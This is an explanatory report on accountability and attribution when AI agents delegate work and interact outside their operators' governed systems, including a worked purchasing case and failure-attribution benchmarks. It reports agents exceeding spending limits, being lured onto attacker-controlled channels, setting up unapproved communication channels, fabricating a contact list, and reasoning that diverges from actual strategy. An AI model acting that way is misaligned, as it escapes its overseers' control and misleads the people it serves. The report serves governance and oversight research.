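# Accountability when AI agents interact outside governed systems

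## What does it take to hold anyone accountable for an AI agent's actions?

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to plan a task, acts through tools such as a web browser, a payment service or a company database, and adjusts its plan to the results. While a chatbot might draft an order for a person to send, an agent sends the order itself. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can change it or switch it off. One company often fills both roles, as when a retailer runs a purchasing agent to restock its shelves. If the retailer instead asks a broker to find the stock using an agent, the broker is the operator and the retailer, which receives and pays for the goods, is the principal.

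Agents can also pass work to other agents. A purchasing agent might ask a second agent to compare prices, and the second might ask a third for information. A delegation chain is the sequence of principals and agents through which a task and the authority to carry it out pass, and each handover is a hop. The Model Context Protocol gives agents a common way to connect to tools and data sources. The Agent2Agent protocol gives agents a common way to find one another, exchange messages and hand over tasks, even if different companies built them.

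Long chains of agents across several companies are still unusual. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, consulted a selection of firms and found that few had deliberately connected agents to one another. Most ran productivity agents for their own staff, or narrow customer-facing agents under strict rules. But the components for longer chains already exist. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, though people still negotiate for the suppliers, and since January 2026 some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an agent to complete purchases for them. In a summary published with the study, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) adds that none of the failures it covers is entirely new, but that agents make them faster and larger and leave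 people fewer chances to step in.

### The governed perimeter

Within its own systems, an organisation can identify an agent by giving each running copy its own identity and tying that identity to a named owner. It can authorise the agent by granting specific permissions and having its systems refuse everything else. It can record the agent's messages, tool calls and handovers, and it can stop the agent by suspending it or withdrawing its access. An organisation's governed perimeter is the set of systems within which it can do all four. An exchange between agents is off-perimeter if at least one responsible organisation's perimeter does not cover it.

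Some of these functions can fail in an interaction while others still work. Suppose several agents share one service account. The company enforces the account's permissions, logs every call and can close the account immediately, but the log cannot show which agent made a given call or for whom. In another case, a manager lowers a spending limit halfway through a negotiation, but the agent checked its limit only at the start. The company can still identify, record and stop the agent, but authorisation has failed. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which someone shuts down a supervising agent and the sub-agents it launched keep running. The sub-agents never received the order to stop, though they may still have valid identities and permissions.

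Governance is also limited when an agent deals with outsiders. A company may be able to identify its own agent, check its authority, log its side of the conversation and switch it off at any time. But switching the agent off after it has closed a deal does not cancel the deal, and the counterparty (the agent or organisation on the other side) may already have shipped the goods. Describing an agent as "under governance" is therefore not very informative without specifying which of these four functions worked, and at which hop.

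### Answering to a forum

None of the four functions amounts to accountability. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) is the usual starting point for defining it. Bovens was writing about the European Union and wanted a definition narrow enough to test. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. It need not be the party that gave the actor its task, and a court usually is not.

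Under this definition, a company that volunteers a statement of its own choosing is not accountable, because it has no obligation to a forum. A company that publishes all its logs is transparent, but perhaps nobody in particular will read them and ask questions. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, since otherwise it is only supplying information. He says "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, often cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. He also separates accountability from control, which steers conduct in advance through orders, incentives and permissions without requiring anyone to explain anything. A company with a flawless perimeter therefore controls its agents and has good evidence about them, but it is accountable only if someone demands an explanation and can act on the answer.

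Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same test to the AI itself and finds that too often people cannot question a system, discuss its conduct with it or sanction it. Reid and colleagues argue that agents' identities are transient and that neither dismissal nor liability deters them. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, see more scope for holding the software itself accountable. In their imagined example, robots are delivering supplies after an earthquake and one arrives hours late. A human operator questions it and learns that it hit an unmapped obstacle. It had not asked for a new aerial survey because a rule allowed such requests only when the map was at least a day old. The operator shortens that period to an hour for every robot and sends a drone with the urgent supplies.

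The robots in this story give information and answer follow-up questions, which is much of what Bovens asks for. Cranefield and Oren go further and expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. That may hold for software designed to weigh sanctions, but it is a much less safe assumption about language models, whose written reasoning does not always match the strategy they follow, as Reid and colleagues note. An agent's account of itself is useful evidence, but an investigator should check it against other records. A person or an organisation has to bear the consequences.

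In Bovens's description of parliamentary government, accountability runs in the opposite direction to delegation. Voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and the accounts go back up the chain. Everyone in the middle receives accounts from those below, as a forum, and gives them to those above, as an actor. A chain of AI agents has the same structure, but the middle links are software, so the operator behind each one has to give the account. An outside operator may not owe the original principal an account. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that the distance between the user's intent and the final act can produce an "accountability vacuum", and doubt that a user can reasonably be expected to audit an agent many steps down the chain.

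Large organisations faced a similar problem long before AI. Bovens calls it the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who did what. A common workaround is to hold the whole organisation to account and let it deal with individuals internally. This would also work for agents if one company ran all of them. But if a chain of agents passes through three companies, the forum must first find out which company to hold to account.

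### Attribution and liability

Finding out who did what involves two separate inquiries. Causal attribution identifies which agent or step caused an outcome, and principal attribution identifies which person or organisation authorised the agent that acted.

Reid and colleagues identify three ways causal attribution can fail. The record may be incomplete. It may be complete but still not let investigators identify the decisive step. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable on their own, and can be attributed only to the participating agents together. Better records help with the first two problems but not the third. Principal attribution fails when agents share credentials, when one agent serves several people and nobody logs whose task it was doing, or when the identity system never linked the agent to an owner. Reid and colleagues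 think existing technology can close these gaps within a single organisation. Shapira and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, are more pessimistic about current agents, which in their view lack verifiable identity and reliable authentication, two of the foundations of meaningful accountability.

An investigator may be able to identify the agent that took an action but not who authorised the work, or the reverse. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that delegates a task to a second agent. The second agent picks a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call, but not the first agent's instruction or the second agent's choice of the add-on during the task. An investigator can therefore see who executed the call but cannot trace it back to whoever started the task. The paper proposes measuring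 this with "attribution completeness", the fraction of actions whose whole chain an investigator can recover. If a company can do this for 60 of 100 actions, its score is 0.6. This is a fair test of a logging system, but it is little help to someone whose loss came from one of the other 40 actions. Conversely, a shared company account may make clear which firm authorised the work but leave no way to tell which of its agents went wrong.

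Attribution gives a forum facts that it still has to judge. Causing something is not enough to make anyone answerable for it. Cranefield and Oren borrow the political scientist Melvin Dubnick's example of a passenger who leaves a bus seat empty between two strangers who later marry. The passenger helped cause the marriage, but nobody will call the passenger to account for it. Conversely, a minister may have to answer to parliament for a blunder by an official they have never met.

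Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, differs from accountability. A company can pay damages under a settlement without explaining anything, or face an auditor's questions without owing any money. Courts are one of several kinds of forum. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind, because courts judge conduct against detailed standards set in advance.

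### Three tiers of shared rules

How hard it is to hold anyone accountable for an agent's actions depends on what the organisations behind the agents have agreed. Reid and colleagues sort interactions into three tiers by the minimum governance the agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. It sets their permissions, holds all the logs and can intervene anywhere, so both kinds of attribution are mostly routine administration.

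Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they may negotiate among themselves or a marketplace may impose. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because the two national regulators involved work within one international framework. Each organisation still sees only its own agents and keeps its own logs. Unless the framework also provides shared identities and a log that all participants can trust, the attribution chain breaks at the boundary between companies.

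Open environments have no common rules. An agent meets counterparties on public infrastructure, and nobody has the authority to issue identities to all of them or make them keep records. An organisation may be unable to tell who is behind a counterparty, or even whether the counterparty is an agent or a person. Some participants may adopt voluntary standards and deal only with others who do the same, but Reid and colleagues describe the infrastructure for this as largely immature.

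The tiers describe shared rules and don't directly show what any particular organisation can see. For example, two agents in the same company may exchange messages over a channel that the company never logs. This exchange belongs to the singular tier but is still off-perimeter. An investigator can use the tier to judge what help to expect from the other side, which may come from a colleague, be required by contract, or not come at all.

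### A purchase through four agents

An invented case illustrates these distinctions. A company needs server parts and authorises its purchasing agent, A, to spend up to $10,000. A delegates the search to B, another of the company's agents, and B engages C, an outside broker's agent. C finds the parts and commits the company to pay $14,000 to a supplier, whose agent, D, accepts the order. B and C exchanged their messages on a channel that the company does not log.

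The buyer's reach shrinks along the chain:

| Hop | Identify | Authorise | Record | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer to A | yes | yes, up to $10,000 | yes | yes |
| A to B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B to C | B only | B only | no | B only |
| C to D | no | no | no | no |

The hop from A to B falls under singular governance. The later hops could fall under either of the other tiers. If the buyer, broker and supplier all trade on one marketplace and have accepted its terms, they are in a federation. If B found C in a public directory, and C found D the same way, they are in the open.

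Reid and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a company cuts its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the outset, so it closes the deal above the new limit. There is only one agent on each side, and what happened is clear. When four agents are involved and a hop in the middle is unrecorded, the same invoice could have several explanations. B may have left the limit out of its instructions. B may have passed it on correctly, and C may have exceeded it. Or B may have written "10,000" and meant the total, while C took it for the price before tax and delivery.

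An investigator has to establish who acted, on whose authority, and within what limits. C placed the order, but that is only part of the answer if B's message caused the overspend. C may have acted on the buyer's authority, as it presumably told D, or only on the broker's. The buyer set a limit of $10,000, but the limit that matters for each agent is the one it actually received, and C's was in messages that nobody at the buyer kept.

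Last, the investigator must ask who can remedy the failure. Drawing on research into public services, Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy: correcting the error, sanctioning those responsible, paying compensation and preventing a recurrence. In this case, different parties can provide them. The broker could pay the extra $4,000, and a court might order it to. The buyer can start logging the channel between B and C immediately, but it needs the supplier's consent to cancel the order.

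## How do agents' interactions leave the systems that govern them?

In the server-parts example, the buyer lost sight of its purchase when its agent B made an ordinary request, asking a broker's agent to find a supplier. The buyer's staff may have wanted exactly that. Interactions often leave governed systems this way, because somebody allowed it or nobody thought to forbid it. The routes out differ in which of the four functions (identifying, authorising, recording and stopping an agent) fails, and in how much of the interaction the organisation's own log still shows.

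### Work handed to another organisation

Suppose a company allows its purchasing agent to hire outside brokers. When the agent hands over a task, the company can check that the broker is on its approved list and that the order is within budget. After that, the company controls only its own side of the exchange. It cannot inspect how the broker's agent works or read the broker's logs. The company can withdraw its request, but only the broker can stop the broker's agent.

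The company's log therefore holds the instruction it sent, the address it sent it to and the reply. It doesn't show what the broker's agent did in between, or which other agents it engaged. The two companies may also attach different meanings to a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised", so both logs can be accurate and still support different versions of the deal. The broker has a similar problem with agents it receives. When an agent arrives from elsewhere, the receiving platform may be unable to identify the organisation responsible for it or verify the connection, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. All of this can happen without anyone breaking a rule, since the company wanted to delegate.

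A company can have the same blind spot inside a service it pays for. Vendors now sell ready-made agents and build them into office software, so a customer can deploy one without technical staff. A call to such a service may look like a single step even if the service splits the work among several sub-agents. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, warn that sub-agents can have their own hidden prompts, memories and credentials. If the vendor exposes none of this, the customer's log contains only the request and the result.

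Recording has failed here, and authorisation rests partly on trust, because the customer approved the service as a whole and cannot check the individual steps. The customer can cut off the service's access to its data, but may not be able to stop a job already under way. Reid and colleagues would still classify this as singular governance, because they treat a company and the vendor that runs its agent as jointly deploying one agent, over which the company keeps authority. That may be the right way to assign responsibility, but a company can have full authority over a system and still see very little of what it does.

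Unlike the broker's supplier, the vendor works for the customer, so the customer can make access to the vendor's internal records a condition of purchase. If the contract didn't mention those records, a vendor that withholds them has probably broken no rule.

### Agents that nobody registered

Anyone who can call an API, the interface through which one program uses another, can create an agent. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, conclude that a company has to search for its agents rather than rely on a list of them. They work for Aurite AI, which builds controls for agents, and their paper argues about design without reporting measured outcomes. Their argument is still a good one, because identity checks, permission checks and logs only work on agents that go through them. All three miss an agent that never does, and nobody can stop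 it if they don't know it exists.

What the company's log records depends on where the agent runs. If an employee runs an agent on a personal laptop and gives it work documents, the log may record only that the employee opened the documents.

Having to register agents can lead people to run them outside governed systems. An agent may exist for a single task, and Oswal and Cadeddu argue that if a person has to register it first, staff will either skip registration or find it so slow that they run the agent elsewhere. Personal agents make this easier. Reid and colleagues observe that people who use open-source agents such as OpenClaw at home can approve their own use, without the risk and compliance checks that slow companies down. An employee who installs one for work skips the same checks.

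Borrowed credentials are harder to notice because every control appears to work. Suppose an employee gives an agent their password and the agent deletes 400 customer records overnight. The company's systems mistake the agent for the employee, apply the employee's permissions and log each deletion under the employee's name. Any later log that draws on those entries will contain the same error. The authorisation is also weaker than it looks, because the company granted those permissions to a person who might need to delete one record but was unlikely to delete 400. The company can stop the agent by suspending the account, which also locks out the employee, but someone first has to suspect that an agent is involved.

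Practices like these appear to be widespread. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Like shared service accounts, shared keys make it harder to tell from the log which agent acted.

This route is the most likely to involve a broken rule, usually a staff policy on approved software or password sharing. But a supplier may add an agent to a product the company already uses, and staff may start relying on it without anyone having decided to adopt it. And if the company itself issued the shared key, its staff were following instructions.

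### Channels outside the agreed ones

Agents need some medium to interact through, such as a network, a messaging protocol or a marketplace. Reid and colleagues call this the substrate. They use the term "substrate escape" for cases where an outside party or a piece of text induces a running agent to act on channels or infrastructure that its operator does not control. For example, a customer's assistant might propose that a company's service agent leave the chat window on the company's website and continue the conversation elsewhere. If the agent follows, any shared rules that governed the original channel no longer apply, and the company may not know that the conversation has moved. In a test by the security company Zenity Labs, an agent ended up answering an attacker's bot over an outside messaging service.

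The word "escape" is a little misleading, since in the main definition the initiative comes from outside. The same study's glossary is looser and would also cover an agent that calls an external tool. The distinction matters when deciding who was at fault. A counterparty that lures an agent away from a marketplace has probably broken the marketplace's terms, while a customer who prefers another app has done nothing wrong. If the operator never limited which services its agent could connect to, the agent hasn't exceeded any limit either. Reid and colleagues treat the missing limit as a design failure by the operator.

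Authorisation fails first in these cases, because nobody approved the new channel and nothing blocked it. Recording fails as a result. The log shows the conversation up to the move and perhaps an outgoing connection, so a reader could easily conclude that the customer got an answer and left. The company can still stop its own agent if it notices the move.

Agents can also set up channels without any outsider prompting them. In AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, models from several companies share a workspace. When the organisers asked them to interact with agents elsewhere, the models created a code repository as a public contact point, with files explaining how other agents could reach them. They revised these contact conventions when exchanges went badly, and they added themselves to public registries of agents. This was not a failure of governance, because the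 organisers had asked for outside contact.

A company whose agents did the same thing could have more trouble. Its systems might allow an agent to create a repository, write files and read web pages, and each action would pass its check. Together, these actions would create a communication channel that nobody had approved, because the permissions covered individual actions and nobody had considered whether to permit a channel. The log would show what the agent wrote but not who read it, and a reply would look like any other web page the agent visited. If the company switched the agent off, the repository would stay online as a contact point.

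A complete log of such a channel might not help much either. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that deal with one another repeatedly may drift into shorthand that people cannot read without special tools. They also say nobody has yet seen agents build or take over shared infrastructure at scale, so this route is still mostly a potential problem for companies.

### Influence without a message

One agent can affect another without contacting it. Reid and colleagues count a shared file as a link between agents, and say that agents working for different people in the same company may already encounter each other through documents, calendars and code. Suppose one agent enters the wrong delivery date in a shared calendar. Three days later another agent, working for a different manager, reads the entry and books a lorry. Neither agent sent the other a message or a task, so there was no direct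 exchange to record. Something similar happened in AI Village, where one agent invented a contact list, another created an empty file with a matching name, and others took the file as proof that the list was real.

In the calendar example, all four functions seem to work. The company can identify both agents, both had permission to do what they did, the log records both actions, and the company can stop either agent. But the two log entries are routine, three days apart, and have nothing to connect them, so the company has no record of the interaction.

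Surapani and colleagues separate a delegation graph, which maps who passed authority to whom, from a provenance graph, which maps where content came from and where it can go. The calendar entry would appear only in the provenance graph. A company that traces its agents' handovers but not the origin of what they read will miss it, even though nobody broke a rule and nothing left the company's systems. If the file is in a public repository, the company may also be unable to identify who or what wrote it.

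Agents increasingly write the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues report work by the UK AI Security Institute showing that the share of Model Context Protocol tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Coding agents wrote most of these, presumably often for a human developer who looked at the result, so the figure doesn't measure unsupervised influence. But it does mean that an agent using a public tool will often be running something another agent wrote.

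### Customers that turn out to be agents

A company may build a service for people and find that some customers use software to contact it on their behalf. Suppose a customer asks an assistant to get a refund, and the assistant negotiates with the company's service agent. The company's log contains the whole conversation and the right customer account, but it wrongly records the exchange as one between an agent and a person.

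Identification has failed only in part here, since the company knows whose account it is dealing with. Authorisation is less certain. If the assistant accepts a voucher instead of a refund, the company cannot tell whether the customer agreed to that or the assistant chose it. The company can end the conversation, but it cannot control the assistant.

Reid and colleagues warn that companies may wrongly classify such a service as a closed system in which they govern every agent. The companies may also have tested it only with human customers, who type slowly and get bored, so those tests are a poor guide to how it will behave with another agent.

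The customer has broken a rule only if the terms of service forbid agents or require customers to declare them. Such terms are hard to enforce, because even if a company offers a separate interface for agents, an undeclared agent can still use the one for people. Declaration works better when everyone in a transaction has adopted the same system. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, for instance, the merchant, the merchant's bank and the customer's bank can all recognise that an agent made the purchase.

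### How common is this?

Few firms yet connect their agents to one another on purpose, and the Cipher Brief piece says most agents do not move freely between companies, so authorised delegation to outside agents is probably still uncommon. The other routes mostly don't require anyone to plan connections between agents, so a company with no multi-agent projects may still be exposed through borrowed passwords, shared calendars and customers' AI assistants.

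Only 24% of organisations in a survey sponsored by Gravitee have full visibility of communication between agents, according to nocode.tech's *88% of Companies Have Already Seen AI Agent Security Failures*. Gravitee sells software for managing APIs and agents' traffic. Published descriptions of the sample differ. Gravitee's press release *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* describes 750 technology leaders in the US and UK, whom the research company Opinion Matters surveyed in December 2025. The news site Claw Times gives the sample as 919 executives and practitioners. These may be two separate polls, in which case it is unclear which one produced the 24% figure.

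The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, ran another survey for Strata, which sells identity software. Its report, *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), describes a growing gap between companies' adoption of agents and their readiness for them. The survey reportedly found that 28% of organisations can trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

Because of the words "full" and "all", a company that can see 95% of its agents' exchanges has to give the same answer as one that can see none, so these surveys do not show that three-quarters of companies see none of these exchanges. The surveys also count companies rather than interactions, so a firm with one unlogged channel that carries ten messages a year counts the same as a firm whose unlogged channel carries a million.

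A survey by Salt Security, another vendor, comes closer to measuring what companies cannot see. Claw Times reports that 48.9% of the 327 security leaders surveyed had no visibility into machine-to-machine traffic. That traffic includes ordinary programs exchanging data, so some of what these companies cannot see does not involve agents.

A deeper problem with self-reports is that people cannot report what they have never noticed, so companies can look better informed than they are. A security chief may claim full visibility because there are no unregistered agents, or because nobody has looked for them. In a separate survey, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their environments. The two surveys used different samples, but as an illustration, if that figure and Gravitee's 24% applied to the same companies, at least 6% of them would be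 claiming full visibility of their agents' communications while having agents they didn't know about. Claw Times also describes a VentureBeat survey of 108 enterprises, in which 82% of executives said their policies protected them from unauthorised agent actions, but only 21% of organisations could see what their agents were doing as they ran.

The sponsors have the opposite incentive, because a wide gap helps them sell products. Gravitee cited its survey when it launched a gateway for monitoring agents. A sponsor can get an alarming result without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions, deciding what counts as "full" and putting the worst number in the headline.

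The surveys' figures for security incidents show how much such choices might change a result. A Gravitee press release on CIO Dive (2026) says that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" an agent-related incident in the past year. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey on unknown agents found 65%. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which the agent-security company Zenity commissioned, reports nearly half. The samples differ, and suspecting an incident is much easier than confirming one, but figures that vary by about 40 points don't provide a usable estimate of how common incidents are.

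One bias makes the gap look smaller and another makes it look larger, so there is no simple way to correct for them. The surveys are decent evidence that many technology managers know they cannot see everything their agents exchange, which is awkward to admit. But they are very weak evidence of how often agents interact outside the systems that govern them.

Counts taken from actual systems avoid some of these problems. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public repositories that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. But non-human identities include ordinary software accounts, and a tool in a repository may never run. Neither count measures how many exchanges agents have with each other or how many of those go unrecorded.

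Oswal and Cadeddu propose a way for a company to get a better count of its own ungoverned agents. The company would compare the code that creates agents, the deployments that run them and the credentials issued to them, then investigate any mismatches. A running program that holds a credential but appears in nobody's code may well be an ungoverned agent. They have built software for this but have not yet added it to their running system, and they report no results. The comparison could give a company a minimum count of its unregistered agents, but it would probably miss agents that log in as a real person, such as one using an employee's password or a customer's assistant using the customer's account.

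## What can still be established when part of a delegation chain is unrecorded?

A company that cannot count its unrecorded exchanges may still discover one when a bill arrives. In the server-parts example, the buyer set a limit of $10,000 but receives an invoice for $14,000, and it has no copy of what its agent B and the broker's agent C wrote to each other. An investigator can still learn a lot from the messages on either side of the gap, but may not be able to determine who should pay the extra $4,000.

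### Three ways to lose the cause

Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of causal attribution failure: traceability, where the record is incomplete; classification, where the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify; and diffuse causation, where no step is decisive. The purchase could go wrong in any of these ways. The unlogged channel between B and C causes a traceability failure. A classification failure could occur even if the buyer had every message. Suppose B's instruction to C reads "about $10,000, but reliability matters most", and C buys very reliable parts for $14,000. Two careful readers could disagree about whether B's instruction was too loose or C read too much into it.

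As an example of diffuse causation, suppose the buyer set no limit and expected to pay $9,500. A asked for fast delivery, B asked for a longer warranty, and C chose a supplier with a better reputation. Each choice was sensible and added $1,500, so the bill came to $14,000. Reversing any one choice would still have left the buyer $3,000 over its estimate.

Better record-keeping would supply missing entries. Reid and colleagues expect it to solve classification as well, but experiments with complete records suggest that this is too optimistic.

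### The purchase with one hop missing

Suppose the supplier hands over its order records after the buyer disputes the invoice. The table shows the messages first as a complete log, then without the exchange between B and C.

| Time | Message | Complete log | Log without the B–C exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Buyer to A | Buy the parts, at most $10,000 in total | Same |
| 10:02 | A to B | Find a supplier, at most $10,000 in total | Same |
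| 10:05 | B to C | Find and order the parts, at most $10,000 in total | No entry |
| 10:20 | C to B | Supplier found, ordering now | No entry |
| 10:21 | C to D | Order for $14,000 on the buyer's behalf | Same |
| 10:22 | D to C | Order accepted | Same |

With the complete log, the investigator can see that the limit reached C intact and that C exceeded it at 10:21. Without the exchange, some of this is still clear. The buyer authorised at most $10,000. A passed the limit on correctly, so A is no longer a suspect. C placed the order, and the limit was lost somewhere between 10:02 and 10:21. But the investigator cannot tell what B told C, or even whether C's instructions came from B. At least three accounts fit the remaining entries:

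| Account | What happened in the gap | Extra record that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| B asked for too much | B left out the limit or gave a higher one | A copy of B's outgoing message, saved by the buyer |
| C exceeded its instructions | B passed on the limit and C ignored it | The broker's copy of B's message, with the limit in it |
| Someone impersonated B | C took its instructions from another sender | The broker's login records, and a network log showing that B never contacted the broker |

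The broker's copy would be the most useful single record, but the broker has money at stake and could have edited it. A matching copy from the buyer would make it much more convincing, which is one reason to have organisations sign the records they share. Login records can also be wrong. If someone stole B's credentials, the broker's system would have logged the impostor as B, and only the buyer's network log might show that it was someone else.

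How much the gap matters depends on what the investigator has to decide. The surviving entries are enough to establish that the buyer never approved $14,000, but not to show that the broker's agent disobeyed its instructions.

Longer delegation chains are more likely to have a gap in the record. Suppose, for illustration, that each hop has a 90% chance of being recorded, independently of the others. The chance that a four-hop chain is fully recorded is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

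It is unrealistic to assume that logging failures are independent, because hops often share a logging system and lose their records together. If all four hops depend on one service that fails 10% of the time, the chain is complete 90% of the time. If each hop fails 10% of the time and the failures never coincide, the chain is complete only 60% of the time. Gaps also follow patterns. Nobody logs the channel between B and C, so every purchase that uses it leaves an incomplete record, however high the company's average logging rate. Hops between companies are harder to record than hops within one, and anyone with something to hide will prefer a channel without a log.

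### Finding the faulty agent in a full record

Researchers have tested whether language models can identify the agent and step responsible for a failure from the log of the run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used dataset for this, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer real-world questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step at fault, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

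Zhang and colleagues call an agent's mistaken action in a failed run a decisive error if the run would succeed once that action is replaced with a correct one and the later steps are adjusted to follow correctly from it. If several errors pass this test, the earliest is the decisive one.

The researchers tested language models on the logs in three ways. In the first, the model received the whole log at once. In the second, it received one step at a time until it reported a mistake. In the third, it was asked which half of the log contained the mistake, then asked again about that half, until one step remained. The best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent that made the mistake and 14.2% for identifying the step where it occurred.

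Some of those errors were probably the dataset's fault. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, point out that Who&When records what agents produced but not what they received. They judge that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from such logs. Their own dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems, with each agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, plus metadata about the task and the system's design. They then removed parts of the record to see how much worse the same method did:

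| What the model could read | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline figure of 76% is the relative improvement in finding the step, from 17% to 30%. Removing the inputs leaves a gap like the one in the purchase, where the investigator can see C's order but not what C was told. Without the inputs, the step is much harder to find and the agent is somewhat harder to find.

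Even with the full record, the method blamed the wrong agent in about a third of cases. Chen and colleagues tried re-running the system from each suspected step, but this raised the scores only to 66.7% for identifying the agent and 33.3% for identifying the step. In all these tests, the model had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, which an investigator in a commercial dispute will often lack, the full-record scores fell to 59.1% and 26.1%.

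The two datasets also define the decisive step differently. Chen and colleagues look for the earliest point when failure became inevitable. If another agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blame the missed check. Suppose B drops the spending limit, and A, whose job is to check every order, approves C's order without looking. B is responsible under Zhang and colleagues' rule, but A is responsible under Chen and colleagues' rule. No extra log entry could settle that disagreement, because it concerns what each agent was supposed to do.

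Some newer scores are far higher, but they are not very reliable. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro as a dataset of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know where the fault is. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested models on 311 of these runs, all from an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of them. Two smaller models that Xu and Gao trained on the dataset's labels scored at least 99.7%.

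The trained models had learned a shortcut. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, so always picking the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

Failures that agents produce on their own are a better guide to real investigations. Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each identified the first faulty turn in 54.5% of 55 such failures from another dataset, AFTraj. With so few cases, the true rate could easily lie between about 41% and 68%. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the newest models may do better.

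The best credible results of 2026 therefore identify the agent responsible for a failure about two-thirds of the time, and the step where it went wrong between a third and just over half of the time, depending on the dataset. That is useful to a developer looking for a bug, who can check the suggestion and try again, but it is weak evidence for billing another company for the failure.

Naming the right agent may not be enough in a dispute between companies, because a broker's lawyer would quickly find a mistake about which step caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step, since an agent may act many times in one run.

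Several agents may also share the blame. Who&When and TraceElephant require a single culprit as the answer, so they cannot test whether a model recognises when several agents caused a failure. Another benchmark, Aegis, requires the model to name every faulty agent in a conversation. Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set 20.7% of the time. On a measure that gives partial credit, it scored 50.0%, while blaming every agent scored 49.2%.

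### Finding out whose task it was

An investigator who knows which agent acted may still not know whose authority it was using. Suppose an agent is working on two tasks at once, and only one of them permits it to post to a company channel. The log shows it reading a document, searching the channel, reading a second document, posting a draft summary and writing a report. The investigator can't tell from this list whether the post was authorised, because it doesn't show which task the post was for.

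*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) uses a similar set of five entries to show how ambiguous ordinary logs can be. Grouping the entries by time suggests one task, grouping them by tool suggests two, and grouping them by the identifiers that link related software calls suggests five.

The paper also proves that the problem is general. If a log contains at least two actions and doesn't record which delegation (a grant of authority from a principal to an agent) each one belonged to, nobody can recover that information from the log alone. The actions could be divided between two delegations in different ways, and the log would be identical in each case. The paper's opening example, with six actions, doesn't demonstrate this because its two supposedly different groupings are the same, but the proof doesn't rely on the example.

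An investigator can often make a good guess, even though the proof rules out certainty. If an agent reads sales figures and then posts a sales summary, the two actions are probably part of the same task. Guessing gets harder when many similar tasks overlap.

Mishra and Sharad of Splunk, a log-analysis company owned by Cisco, propose recording the delegation as the agent acts. In their design, agents' requests to their tools pass through a gateway. When a principal delegates a task, the gateway creates an identifier tied to the principal's verified identity. It then attaches the identifier to every tool call the agent makes under that delegation, including retries hours later.

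If the agent passes part of the work to a sub-agent, the new delegation gets its own identifier and a link to its parent. An investigator can then search for everything that happened under the original delegation and all its descendants. The gateway also translates each tool's commands into common verbs such as "read", "write" and "share", so one search covers several tools. If a request has no delegation attached, the gateway logs it as unbound.

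An ordinary session number would not be enough, because one task may run across several sessions and the number doesn't record whether one task came from another. The gateway also has to issue the identifiers itself, since a compromised agent that chose its own could attribute its actions to somebody else's task.

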